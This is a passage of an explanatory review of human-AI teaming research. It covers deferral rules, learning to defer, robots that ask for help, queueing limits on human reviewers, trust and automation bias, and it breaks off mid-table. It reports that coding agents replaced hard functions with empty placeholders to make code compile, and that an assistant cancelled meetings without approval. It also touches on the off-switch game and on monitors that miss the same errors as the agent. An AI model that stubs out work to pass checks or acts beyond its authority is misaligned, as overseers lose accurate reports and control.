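Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. In the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, a typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session and never found out which answers were correct. Only ten papers included such feedback. Where the AI explained its answers, the human–AI pair outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 with feedback and fell short by 0.31 without it. The true value of the positive figure could still be zero, and no experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so the evidence that feedback helps is only suggestive.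 The expense company could try this cheaply by investigating a few claims each month and telling the reviewer which decisions were right.

Whether people can reply to the model may also matter. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, they were right 55.5 percent of the time. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 39 percent by itself, raised their accuracy by about 16 percentage points. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71 percent by itself, raised it by about 24, so people and GPT-4o together also did better than GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions the model couldn't answer. In a separate dataset, people who received fixed advice and couldn't reply did worse on every question the AI got wrong than people working alone did.

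This is the best evidence here for letting the expense reviewer question the agent instead of only showing her its proposal. Both models are old, though. The 16- and 24-point gains are also measured against the person alone, and beating the person alone is easier than beating whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI did better than the person and the person's choices reduced accuracy.

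*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits, usually on short-term measures of a single task. A meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams can still be useful when they don't outperform both. In one randomised study described in the same paper, teams screening cancer patients for clinical trials matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time.

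### Agreement and dispute

Most of these writers would divide a job into parts before assigning anyone to it, and would test the person and machine together. Testing them separately can be misleading. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38 percent of the variation in people's ability to work with AI can't be predicted from how well they work alone. So the best reviewer in the paper-based office may not be the best one to pair with the agent.

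Researchers disagree about whether to give each subtask to whichever side, human or machine, does it better. Scaraggi and colleagues would, much as Fitts's readers did. The 2026 meta-analysis offers some support, since combinations did better when people and AI handled different subtasks, but it can't show that the division caused the improvement. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In the healthcare meta-analysis, by contrast, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. Dekker, Woods and Johnson would expect such trouble at a handover, and would put more effort into the connection between people and machines.

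Levels of automation are also disputed. Feng and colleagues find them useful for telling developers and regulators how an agent should behave, but in 2012 an advisory board to the US Department of Defense recommended abandoning them because it thought they drew attention away from how people and machines would work together and toward the machine alone. A level, like the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", describes a single step better than a whole system.

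Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about what counts as success. The meta-analyses measure performance, and by that standard a person who makes the results slightly worse should be removed. Crootof and colleagues point out that a regulator might accept worse performance to slow a system down or to treat people with respect. For example, an employee accused of fraud may want a person to hear her explanation even if an AI agent would judge it more accurately.

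## Deciding when the system should ask a person

The expense company sends doubtful claims to its reviewer, but the agent still has to judge which claims are doubtful. Engineers call it deferral when a system passes a decision to a person. The simplest rule for when to defer weighs the time the person would spend against the risk of a mistake if the system doesn't ask.

Take a wholesaler whose agent pays suppliers' invoices. Let *p* be the agent's chance of error on an invoice, *q* the person's chance of error, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of the person's time and *w* the cost of waiting. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pL*, and asking has an expected cost of *qL* + *c* + *w*. The agent should therefore ask when

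(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c* + *w*

Suppose an error costs $5,000, the person is wrong 1 percent of the time, and *c* + *w* is $28. If the agent has a 4 percent chance of error, asking saves 0.03 × 5,000 = $150 in expected losses, which is more than $28, so the agent should ask. If its chance of error is 1.2 percent, asking saves only $10, so the agent should pay the invoice without asking. The break-even point is a 1.56 percent chance of error. If an error costs only $500, the break-even point rises to 6.6 percent, because preventing an error saves less.

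The rule treats losses as averaging out over many cases. That works for misdirected payments, but not for an error that bankrupts the company or injures someone. A designer may reasonably require a person's approval for actions that risk such an error, whatever the calculation gives. The rule also treats *w* as fixed, but when the person's queue is full, a new question delays every question behind it, and *w* should include those delays. Estimating *p* and *q* is the hardest part.

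### Asking, acting and waiting

A system may be uncertain about what its user wants, as well as about whether its answer is right. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step.

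Horvitz's method scores each possible outcome between 0 and 1 by its value to the user, then picks the action with the highest expected score. The scores below are invented.

| | She wants a meeting | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these scores, LookOut should do nothing if the chance that she wants a meeting is below 29 percent, ask if it is between 29 and 86 percent, and fill in the appointment above that. Asking is best in the middle range because an unnecessary question is less annoying than an unwanted appointment. If she didn't reply, LookOut withdrew the question after a wait that depended on how likely she was to want help.

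An unanswered question causes more trouble when other people are waiting for the answer. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a team of software assistants, to run its office. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes how each researcher had an assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch or volunteer its user to give a talk.

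The first version of Friday learned from users' answers when to hand over a decision. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself, but this default wasn't safe. One user's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the user hadn't replied in time. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, and later volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

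In the redesigned version, Friday could transfer control more than once. For example, it could ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time, ask again, and only then decide. It chose a sequence by weighing the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of keeping colleagues waiting, and the cost of postponing. The developers' model gave these values for a small meeting in which the user had an active part:

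| Strategy | User in the office | User away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | −277 | −60 million |
| Ask, then decide if there is no reply | 41.9 | 31.4 |
| Ask, postpone, then decide | 42.05 | 28.0 |

Asking helped only if Friday could take the decision back. For a large meeting in which the absent user had a passive role, asking first scored 14.6, the same as deciding at once.

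Ten people used the system heavily over seven months, during which it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The new version never repeated the serious early mistakes. This is encouraging, but the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday wouldn't count them as late and postpone the meeting.

### Learning where the person is likely to be right

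The Electric Elves model assumed that users who replied were always right. Rejection learning, an older approach in machine learning, made a similar simplification: a model handed off any case in which its confidence was low, regardless of whether the next decision-maker would do better.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, use a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, to illustrate the problem. The model is unreliable on melanomas without pigment, so under rejection learning it would pass them to a doctor. But if the model is wrong about 30 percent of these cases and the doctor is wrong about 40 percent, deferring adds errors. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the whole system's results, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it passes on. They tested it with simulated decision-makers, including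 biased and inconsistent ones.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if the only goal is to minimise errors, a system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. This is the basic rule with *c* and *w* set to zero. Their training method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. The correct answer always earns credit in training, and "defer" also earns credit on examples the expert got right.

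Training a model jointly to predict and to defer to a person lets it specialise. In one example, an expert judges every case in a large group correctly, but a simple model can't learn to. A model trained alone has to fit both this group and a smaller one, and it does badly on both. If it is trained with deferral, it can leave the large group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

The method needs records of the expert's past decisions alongside the right answers. A company with a new expense reviewer wouldn't have these records. Old records can also be misleading if the reviewer has improved since, or if she gets worse as the day goes on. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses fatigue by letting the person's accuracy vary with the work she has already done, and by setting lower and upper limits on her workload.

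### A robot that asks when several actions remain

A different approach is to choose an acceptable success rate and have the system ask a person as often as necessary to reach it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which does this for robots that use a language model to plan their actions.

The researchers first collected example situations, typically 400, and labelled the right action in each. For every situation, the language model generated four possible actions. The software added a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and the model gave each of the five a probability. The researchers then found a cutoff low enough to include the right action in nearly all the examples. For a target of 85 percent, the standard formula requires the right action to reach the cutoff in at least

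(400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

of the 400 examples. KnowNo makes the cutoff slightly more cautious to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.

In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that reaches the cutoff. If exactly one remains, it carries that action out. Otherwise it asks a person. For example, suppose the cutoff is 20 percent and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 60 percent and the metal one 30 percent, both remain and the robot asks. If the model gives them 90 and 5 percent, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

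This technique, called conformal prediction, doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, because the cutoff depends on how the model scored the right actions in the examples. A worse model usually leaves more actions in the set, so the robot asks a person for help more often. The method guarantees that, for 99 percent of possible sets of examples, the robot will complete at least the target share of new tasks. For a task with several steps, the method uses the lowest score the model gave a right action at any step.

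The guarantee assumes that new tasks are statistically similar to the examples, that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately, and that the robot can physically do what it plans. It also applies only to the average across tasks, so a robot could succeed at 85 percent of all tasks and still fail every time at one rare, dangerous kind.

In the robot trials, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler method that added actions until their probabilities reached a chosen total.

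| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen tasks (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met its planning targets while asking for help less often than the simpler method. In the kitchen, though, the robot completed far fewer tasks than it planned correctly, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right plan. It also asked for help with two-thirds of the instructions, and a user who is asked that often might prefer to do the task herself. KnowNo controls the error rate but doesn't balance it against the burden of answering questions. The language models in these trials are now several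 generations old, so the procedure is more useful today than the percentages.

### Whether current agents know when to ask

Language-model agents have since become much better at finishing tasks, but they still often fail to ask about missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each, giving them tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when an early wrong guess could already have affected several steps.

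Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AM-Bench*, on newer models. They took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, the context or the restrictions either vague or missing. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Instructions | Task finished | Finished without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
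| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the restrictions were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule in every task they finished. This scoring is harsh, since an agent can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't been given. But an agent can ask before it opens an unfamiliar set of credentials. Across all the incomplete versions, the agents asked in only about 9 to 11 percent of runs in three of the harnesses and 27 percent in the fourth. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model, so a company may be able to get an agent to ask more often without replacing the model.

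The agents received no replies. Huang and colleagues estimated that complete answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when restrictions were missing. A plausible reason is that an agent can't easily start work without a goal, but can proceed when a restriction is missing.

Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent tested on a mix of vague and clear instructions asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95 percent of all cases. The second figure matters because an agent that questioned every instruction would score perfectly on the first.

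Which questions the system asks also matters. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8 percent while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Asking more questions often left the results unchanged or made them worse. *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark, therefore measures the performance gain per question, which a designer could compare with the time and effort a person spends answering one.

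An agent can also state an assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this from asking and from failing to notice that anything is missing. Stating an assumption works best when the user can easily undo the result.

### When the person has a queue

When many agents send questions to one person, whether a question is worth asking can depend on how busy that person is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) extends the basic rule to cover this. Its system defers to the person when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the cost of review plus the extra delay the question will cause, including delay to later questions.

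In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The expert has a 35 percent chance of clearing a question in each round. If no more questions are due, their formulas imply that a system with an empty queue should ask about any answer that is less than 69 percent likely to be right. With five questions already waiting, that threshold falls to 27 percent. The system therefore accepts more mistakes when people are busy, which may be tolerable for trivia questions but not for drug doses. A hospital would do better to hire another reviewer or slow the flow of cases.

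The calculation also assumes that the expert is always right. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption. Its method learns what each agent does well and keeps each agent's workload within long-run limits.

### The system that is confidently wrong

All these methods depend on some sign of uncertainty. Suppose the wholesaler's agent estimates its chance of error on an invoice at 0.5 percent, but a new type of fraud has made the true figure 20 percent. Asking would save (0.20 − 0.01) × 5,000 = $950 and cost $28. But the agent calculates that the person is more likely to be wrong than it is, so it pays the invoice without asking. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off, has the same weakness, because a machine that is certain of what the person wants gains nothing by deferring.

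Saketos and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in two small language models. They had each model answer each medical exam question 20 times and measured its confidence by how much the answers agreed. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A system that treated full agreement as certainty would never ask a person about these questions, though it would get at least a fifth of them wrong.

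Such a system may also never discover the problem, because it learns the right answer only when it asks. Once it trusts a type of answer, it stops collecting the evidence that could change its estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm counters this by assuming the lowest plausible accuracy given the evidence, so it asks more at first. On the medical questions, a system that took the confidence scores at face value had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their algorithm. But they assume that accuracy at each confidence level stays constant, so an algorithm that has learned to trust a type of invoice could miss a fraud that begins later.

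Random audits can detect such a change. The company sends a random sample of invoices to a person, including ones the agent is sure about. If 1 percent of the confident payments are wrong, it takes 299 audits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

At $28 each, 300 audits cost about $8,400. If only one payment in a thousand is wrong, the company needs about 3,000 audits, which cost about $84,000. Audits are therefore a good way to find common errors but an expensive way to find rare ones. They also don't prevent errors in the payments the company doesn't audit.

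A fixed trigger is better for rare errors with high stakes. The wholesaler could require a person to approve every payment above $50,000, however confident the agent is. If it makes 200 such payments a month, the reviews cost $5,600 a month and pay for themselves by preventing one $50,000 mistake about every nine months. Electric Elves let users set similar rules, such as a ban on rescheduling meetings to lunchtime. Most of the questions a trigger produces will be unnecessary, and it covers only dangers someone anticipated. The payment system should enforce the trigger, in case the agent misreads an amount.

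An outside monitor, a separate model or program that checks the agent's actions, can check every payment for much less than a person would charge. Its main drawback is false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 payments are wrong, a monitor that catches 80 percent of the errors and flags 5 percent of the correct payments would send people 80 errors and 495 false alarms. Reviewing all 575 would cost $16,100 and could prevent nearly $400,000 in losses.

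That figure depends on the monitor making different mistakes from the agent. If both use the same model, the monitor might catch only 10 of the errors. The reviews would still be worth their cost in theory, but about 98 percent of the alarms would be false, and a reviewer who has dismissed dozens in a row could easily dismiss a real one. The company would still need random audits to find the other 90 errors, which neither the agent nor the monitor detected.

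## Delay and the limits of human attention

The rule for when to ask a person puts a price on waiting for the answer, but the wait itself can vary from seconds to hours. Response time is the whole time from the system's request to a usable human answer, and it has six parts. Suppose the delivery robot's 30 seconds at the scaffolding break down like this:

| Part | Time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
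| Transmission, both ways | 0.3 s | A faster network |
| Queueing until someone is free | 9 s | More staff or fewer requests |
| Noticing the request | 2 s | A sound or vibration |
| Understanding the situation | 12 s | Clearer video, a note on what the robot has tried |
| Deciding | 4 s | Fewer and clearer options |
| Carrying out the decision | 2.7 s | Simpler controls |

A perfect network would save 1 percent of this time. It could also help indirectly, by allowing sharper video and letting the company send the request to a free worker in another city. But the worker would still need time to work out why a police officer is standing in front of the robot.

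### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of the later parts of the delay come from automated cars that hand control back to the driver. The driver is already in the car and has no queue, so the measured times cover only noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times, the time drivers take to resume control from the automation, from 129 studies. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer than those without one, and drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Drivers also took longer when they had more time before they needed to take over, probably because they used it to check their mirrors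 or adjust their seats.

Three seconds' warning may not be enough, even though the average is 2.72 seconds, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and the averages left out people who never reacted. In simulations by the University of Southampton, drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 30 metres per second, a car travels between 57 and 771 metres in that time.

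Nearly all the studies Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, where a slow reaction can't hurt anyone. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. It cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, where the average for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after they touch the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that 37 drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane.

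Evidence from real roads also suggests that the danger can continue after a takeover. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) studied cars with driver assistance that requires constant attention. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to collide at their current speeds) was shorter in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before.

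Drivers often take over because a situation is getting worse, so the takeover may not have made it more dangerous. But these drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. A remote worker who has just opened a video feed knows less about the situation, so allowing 12 seconds to understand it may be optimistic.

### One reviewer and a queue

Queueing can easily take longer than all the other parts together. Suppose one expense reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes on average. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive independently at random, at an average of *a* per hour, and some take much longer to handle than others. The average time from request to answer is then

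60 / (20 − *a*) minutes

| Requests per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |

At 16 requests an hour, the average request waits 12 minutes and takes three to handle. Although the reviewer is idle for 12 minutes of every hour, three more requests an hour would quadruple the average time to completion, from 15 minutes to an hour. She can't save her idle minutes for a busy spell, and the closer she is to full load, the fewer chances she has to catch up. At 20 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit.

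Sharing a queue reduces delay. If two such reviewers each receive 16 requests an hour, a request takes 15 minutes on average, but the average falls to about eight minutes if they draw all 32 from one queue.

The model assumes that one request doesn't make another more likely. That assumption fails when requests have a shared cause, as when a blackout in San Francisco led many robotaxis to ask for help at once. Suppose a burst water main closes a street, and 30 delivery robots send requests within a minute to a worker who can handle 20 an hour. Even if she does nothing else, the robots wait an average of about 46 minutes for an answer, and the last waits 90. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 10 an hour, she needs three hours to clear the backlog.

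A daily average would not show any of this. Spread over 24 hours, the 30 extra requests raise the rate from 10 to 11.25 an hour, and at that rate the formula predicts an average of seven minutes. The shared cause may also make each request harder, for example if the flood has made the worker's map wrong.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of automated agents one person can supervise without their performance falling. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a way to estimate it for robots in 2003. Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention. During those 20 minutes, the person can attend to 20 / 4 = 5 other agents before returning to the first. In general,

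fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone / time per intervention) + 1

so this person can supervise six agents. Six interventions of four minutes fill the whole 24-minute cycle.

That leaves the person no spare time, and it works only if the agents need help one at a time. If they ask at random times, some have to wait. The person also needs time to remember what each agent was doing. The table applies a standard queueing model to the same six agents, counting an agent as idle while it waits or receives help.

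| | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents ask in turn | None | 5.0 |
| Agents ask at random | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| Same, plus one minute to switch between agents | 9.0 minutes | 3.5 |

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell reported in 2008 that, in experiments with simulated drones, accounting for waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 percent. Most of the delay came from operators not realising that a drone needed their attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only handled exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent.

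In 2009 Huadong Wang and colleagues had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots and control their cameras to search for disaster victims. Performance improved between 4 and 8 robots but got worse at 12, while the operators' workload kept rising.

These limits depend on how much each instruction covers. Julie Adams and colleagues studied a military exercise in which one commander directed a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded. The commander could give one order to a whole group, whereas the fan-out formula assumes that each robot needs a separate order.

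### One engineer and many software agents

Software engineers have recently used the same approach with AI agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to a different programming language. Sumner, who created Bun and whose company now belongs to Anthropic, ported the 535,496 lines of code in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

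He couldn't have approved every change. The project produced 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes), so spending one minute on each would have taken almost ten hours a day. In the busiest hour, he would have had about five seconds for each.

Sumner instead put his attention into the process. He spent three hours with Claude planning how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Bun also already had a test suite with about a million checks. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions to stop the agents from repeating the mistake.

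The agents couldn't always be left alone for long. About two minutes into the first full run, they began interfering with one another's saved work. Later, when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the difficult functions with empty placeholders. One change to the reviewing agents' instructions stopped this within a few hours. A single instruction can correct all 64 agents, or mislead them if it is badly worded.

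Willison (2026) found the number of an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This fits Sumner's statement that the tool had been using the port since June.

The Bun port shows that one person can direct far more than six software agents, but rewriting existing software is a favourable case. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so the agents can settle many questions by running tests instead of asking a person. A team designing a new product has to decide what counts as correct.

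### When review becomes the bottleneck

Ordinary software projects still rely on people to review changes, and AI agents can easily produce more changes than reviewers can read. Microsoft describes an engineer who boarded a flight in January 2026 with only his phone and had AI agents prepare nine sets of changes to .NET, a widely used software platform. Each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so he had created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three of the nine were still open despite his reminders.

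In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), a software executive offers the title as a rule of thumb and attributes almost all of the extra time to waiting. In his example, a bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and five hours to get through review. If an AI agent writes it in three minutes, the total falls from 330 minutes to 303, a saving of 8 percent. The factor of ten is his impression rather than a measurement, but writing code faster saves little whenever waiting takes up most of the time.

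*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for people and AI agents to respond to a simulated chemical spill in a city. In its version of a conventional human-in-the-loop system, five agents wrote one complete plan, which a human commander could only accept or reject. After a second explosion, the agents spent four minutes on a new 25-step plan. The commander was busy and confused by the change of strategy, so he rejected the plan and asked for clarification. The response then stalled for eight minutes.

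In the design Melih and colleagues propose, three human experts and the agents share information and divide the tasks. This design averaged 31.5 simulated casualties, compared with 112.9 for the accept-or-reject system. The accept-or-reject system still did better than people alone, at 185.4, or AI alone, at 240.1.

The simulation is weak evidence about real emergencies. Melih and colleagues built the simulator themselves and recruited only six participants, who must have repeated the exercise many times to complete 20 runs of each version. The comparison was lopsided because the commander decided alone and couldn't edit the plan or approve part of it, though common agent software already allows edits. The paper also looks unfinished. It labels the figure showing the stall a "placeholder", and the first author's email address contains someone else's name. All-or-nothing approval could plausibly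 cause such a stall, but the casualty figures deserve little weight.

### Ways to need less attention

Batching reduces the time lost to switching tasks. If the expense reviewer needs a minute to get back into the work and two minutes per claim, 12 separate claims take her 36 minutes, while 12 together take 25. But if she handles a batch every hour, the average claim waits half an hour before she starts, and its facts may change in the meantime. Software could also group requests by cause and send the remote worker one question about the flooded street instead of 30, but a wrong answer would then misdirect all 30 robots.

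Approving plans instead of steps lets agents work alone for longer, which raises fan-out. But the person can no longer stop a bad step before it happens, and a sound plan can still go wrong, as it did when Sumner's agents filled in empty functions. Plan approval is therefore safest when tests can check the work along the way. The person should also be able to approve part of a plan, so that one doubtful step doesn't delay the other 24.

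If an answer is needed within seconds, a company can pay people to be ready. Michael Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2011 that this works even with strangers hired online. Their retainer model paid workers a small wage to wait, alerted them when a task arrived, and could assemble a group in about two seconds. In a 2012 experiment, they called workers back shortly before a task was due, and the workers began it half a second after it appeared.

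Keeping people on standby leaves them idle much of the time. Suppose 16 requests an hour arrive at random and take three minutes each. With three people on standby, only about 4 percent of requests arrive when everyone is busy, but each person is idle about three-quarters of the time. Standby staff are also an expensive way to handle a sudden rush. Finishing 30 simultaneous requests within six minutes would take 15 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Even a worker who responds in two seconds needs time to understand the problem.

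A safe default limits the harm from a late answer, but it stops work from progressing, and how often this happens depends on the queue. If the expense system holds a payment after 30 minutes without a decision, the simple model implies that about 14 percent of claims will miss the deadline at 16 requests an hour, and 61 percent at 19. This assumes that late claims stay in the reviewer's queue. A default that is safe for one agent may be unsafe when many agents follow it at once. One delivery robot waiting on a pavement is a nuisance, but 30 could block an ambulance crew.

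AI can also filter requests before they reach a person. Microsoft, for example, has AI comment on every proposed change before human reviewers decide. Like the wholesaler's monitor, a filter can miss the same errors as the agent. It may also save less time than the number of requests it removes suggests, because those are usually the quick ones, as the ordinary expense claims were.

*The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) objects that people in such systems receive the most ambiguous and risky cases, often under time pressure and with only a summary. Under these conditions, some will approve requests without reading them properly. A company that filters out the easy requests should therefore give its reviewers more time for each remaining request, which uses up part of the saving.

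## Trust between the person and the machine

A reviewer who approves requests without reading them relies on the machine too much, and one who rechecks every taxi fare, although the agent has never misread one, relies on it too little. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call these errors misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket in 1995 because its navigation system had lost the satellite signal and the crew kept relying on its positions for more than a day.

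Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means accepting another party's output as often as its reliability in that situation warrants. If the expense agent reads printed receipts correctly 99 percent of the time and handwritten ones 70 percent, a reviewer who checks both kinds equally often is badly calibrated, even if she does about the right amount of checking overall.

Relying on a machine is also different from liking it or feeling confident in it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, while reliance is what the person does. A reviewer may enjoy the agent's polite messages and still check its sums, or distrust it and approve everything because the workday is almost over. A company that wants to measure reliance has to look at the reviewer's decisions, since a survey would measure only her attitude.

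*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports how often physicians accepted a language model's correct answers and how often they resisted its wrong ones. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 percent of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time.

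The two rates are similar, but the model was right in 171 of these disagreements and the physician in only 48. The physicians therefore missed 61 useful corrections and accepted 17 harmful ones. These counts imply that the model was right in about 87.5 percent of all decisions, so the physicians, like the people who judged fake hotel reviews, would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

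The physicians also relied heavily on whether a cited source seemed to support the model. When one did, they adopted correct advice 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.0 percent otherwise. When their own answer was correct and the model's was wrong, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 23 of 25 if none did, though these counts are small. The problem is hard because answers with a supporting source really were more reliable, so relying on sources helped physicians on most questions but misled them when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

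### The ironies of automation

A person has to see a machine fail sometimes to learn how much to rely on it, but good automation rarely fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this and related problems in industrial plants. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens.

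People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and the operator needs more skill than usual because the process is probably behaving abnormally. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which need people least often, may need the most spending on training them.

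A 2025 medical study suggests how quickly skills might fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies Bainbridge described remained, even though technology had since become faster and more reliable.

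### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it produces errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The expense reviewer makes an error of commission if she rejects a valid claim because the agent labeled it a duplicate, and an error of omission if she overlooks a fake invoice because the agent didn't flag it.

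*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
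|---|---|---|
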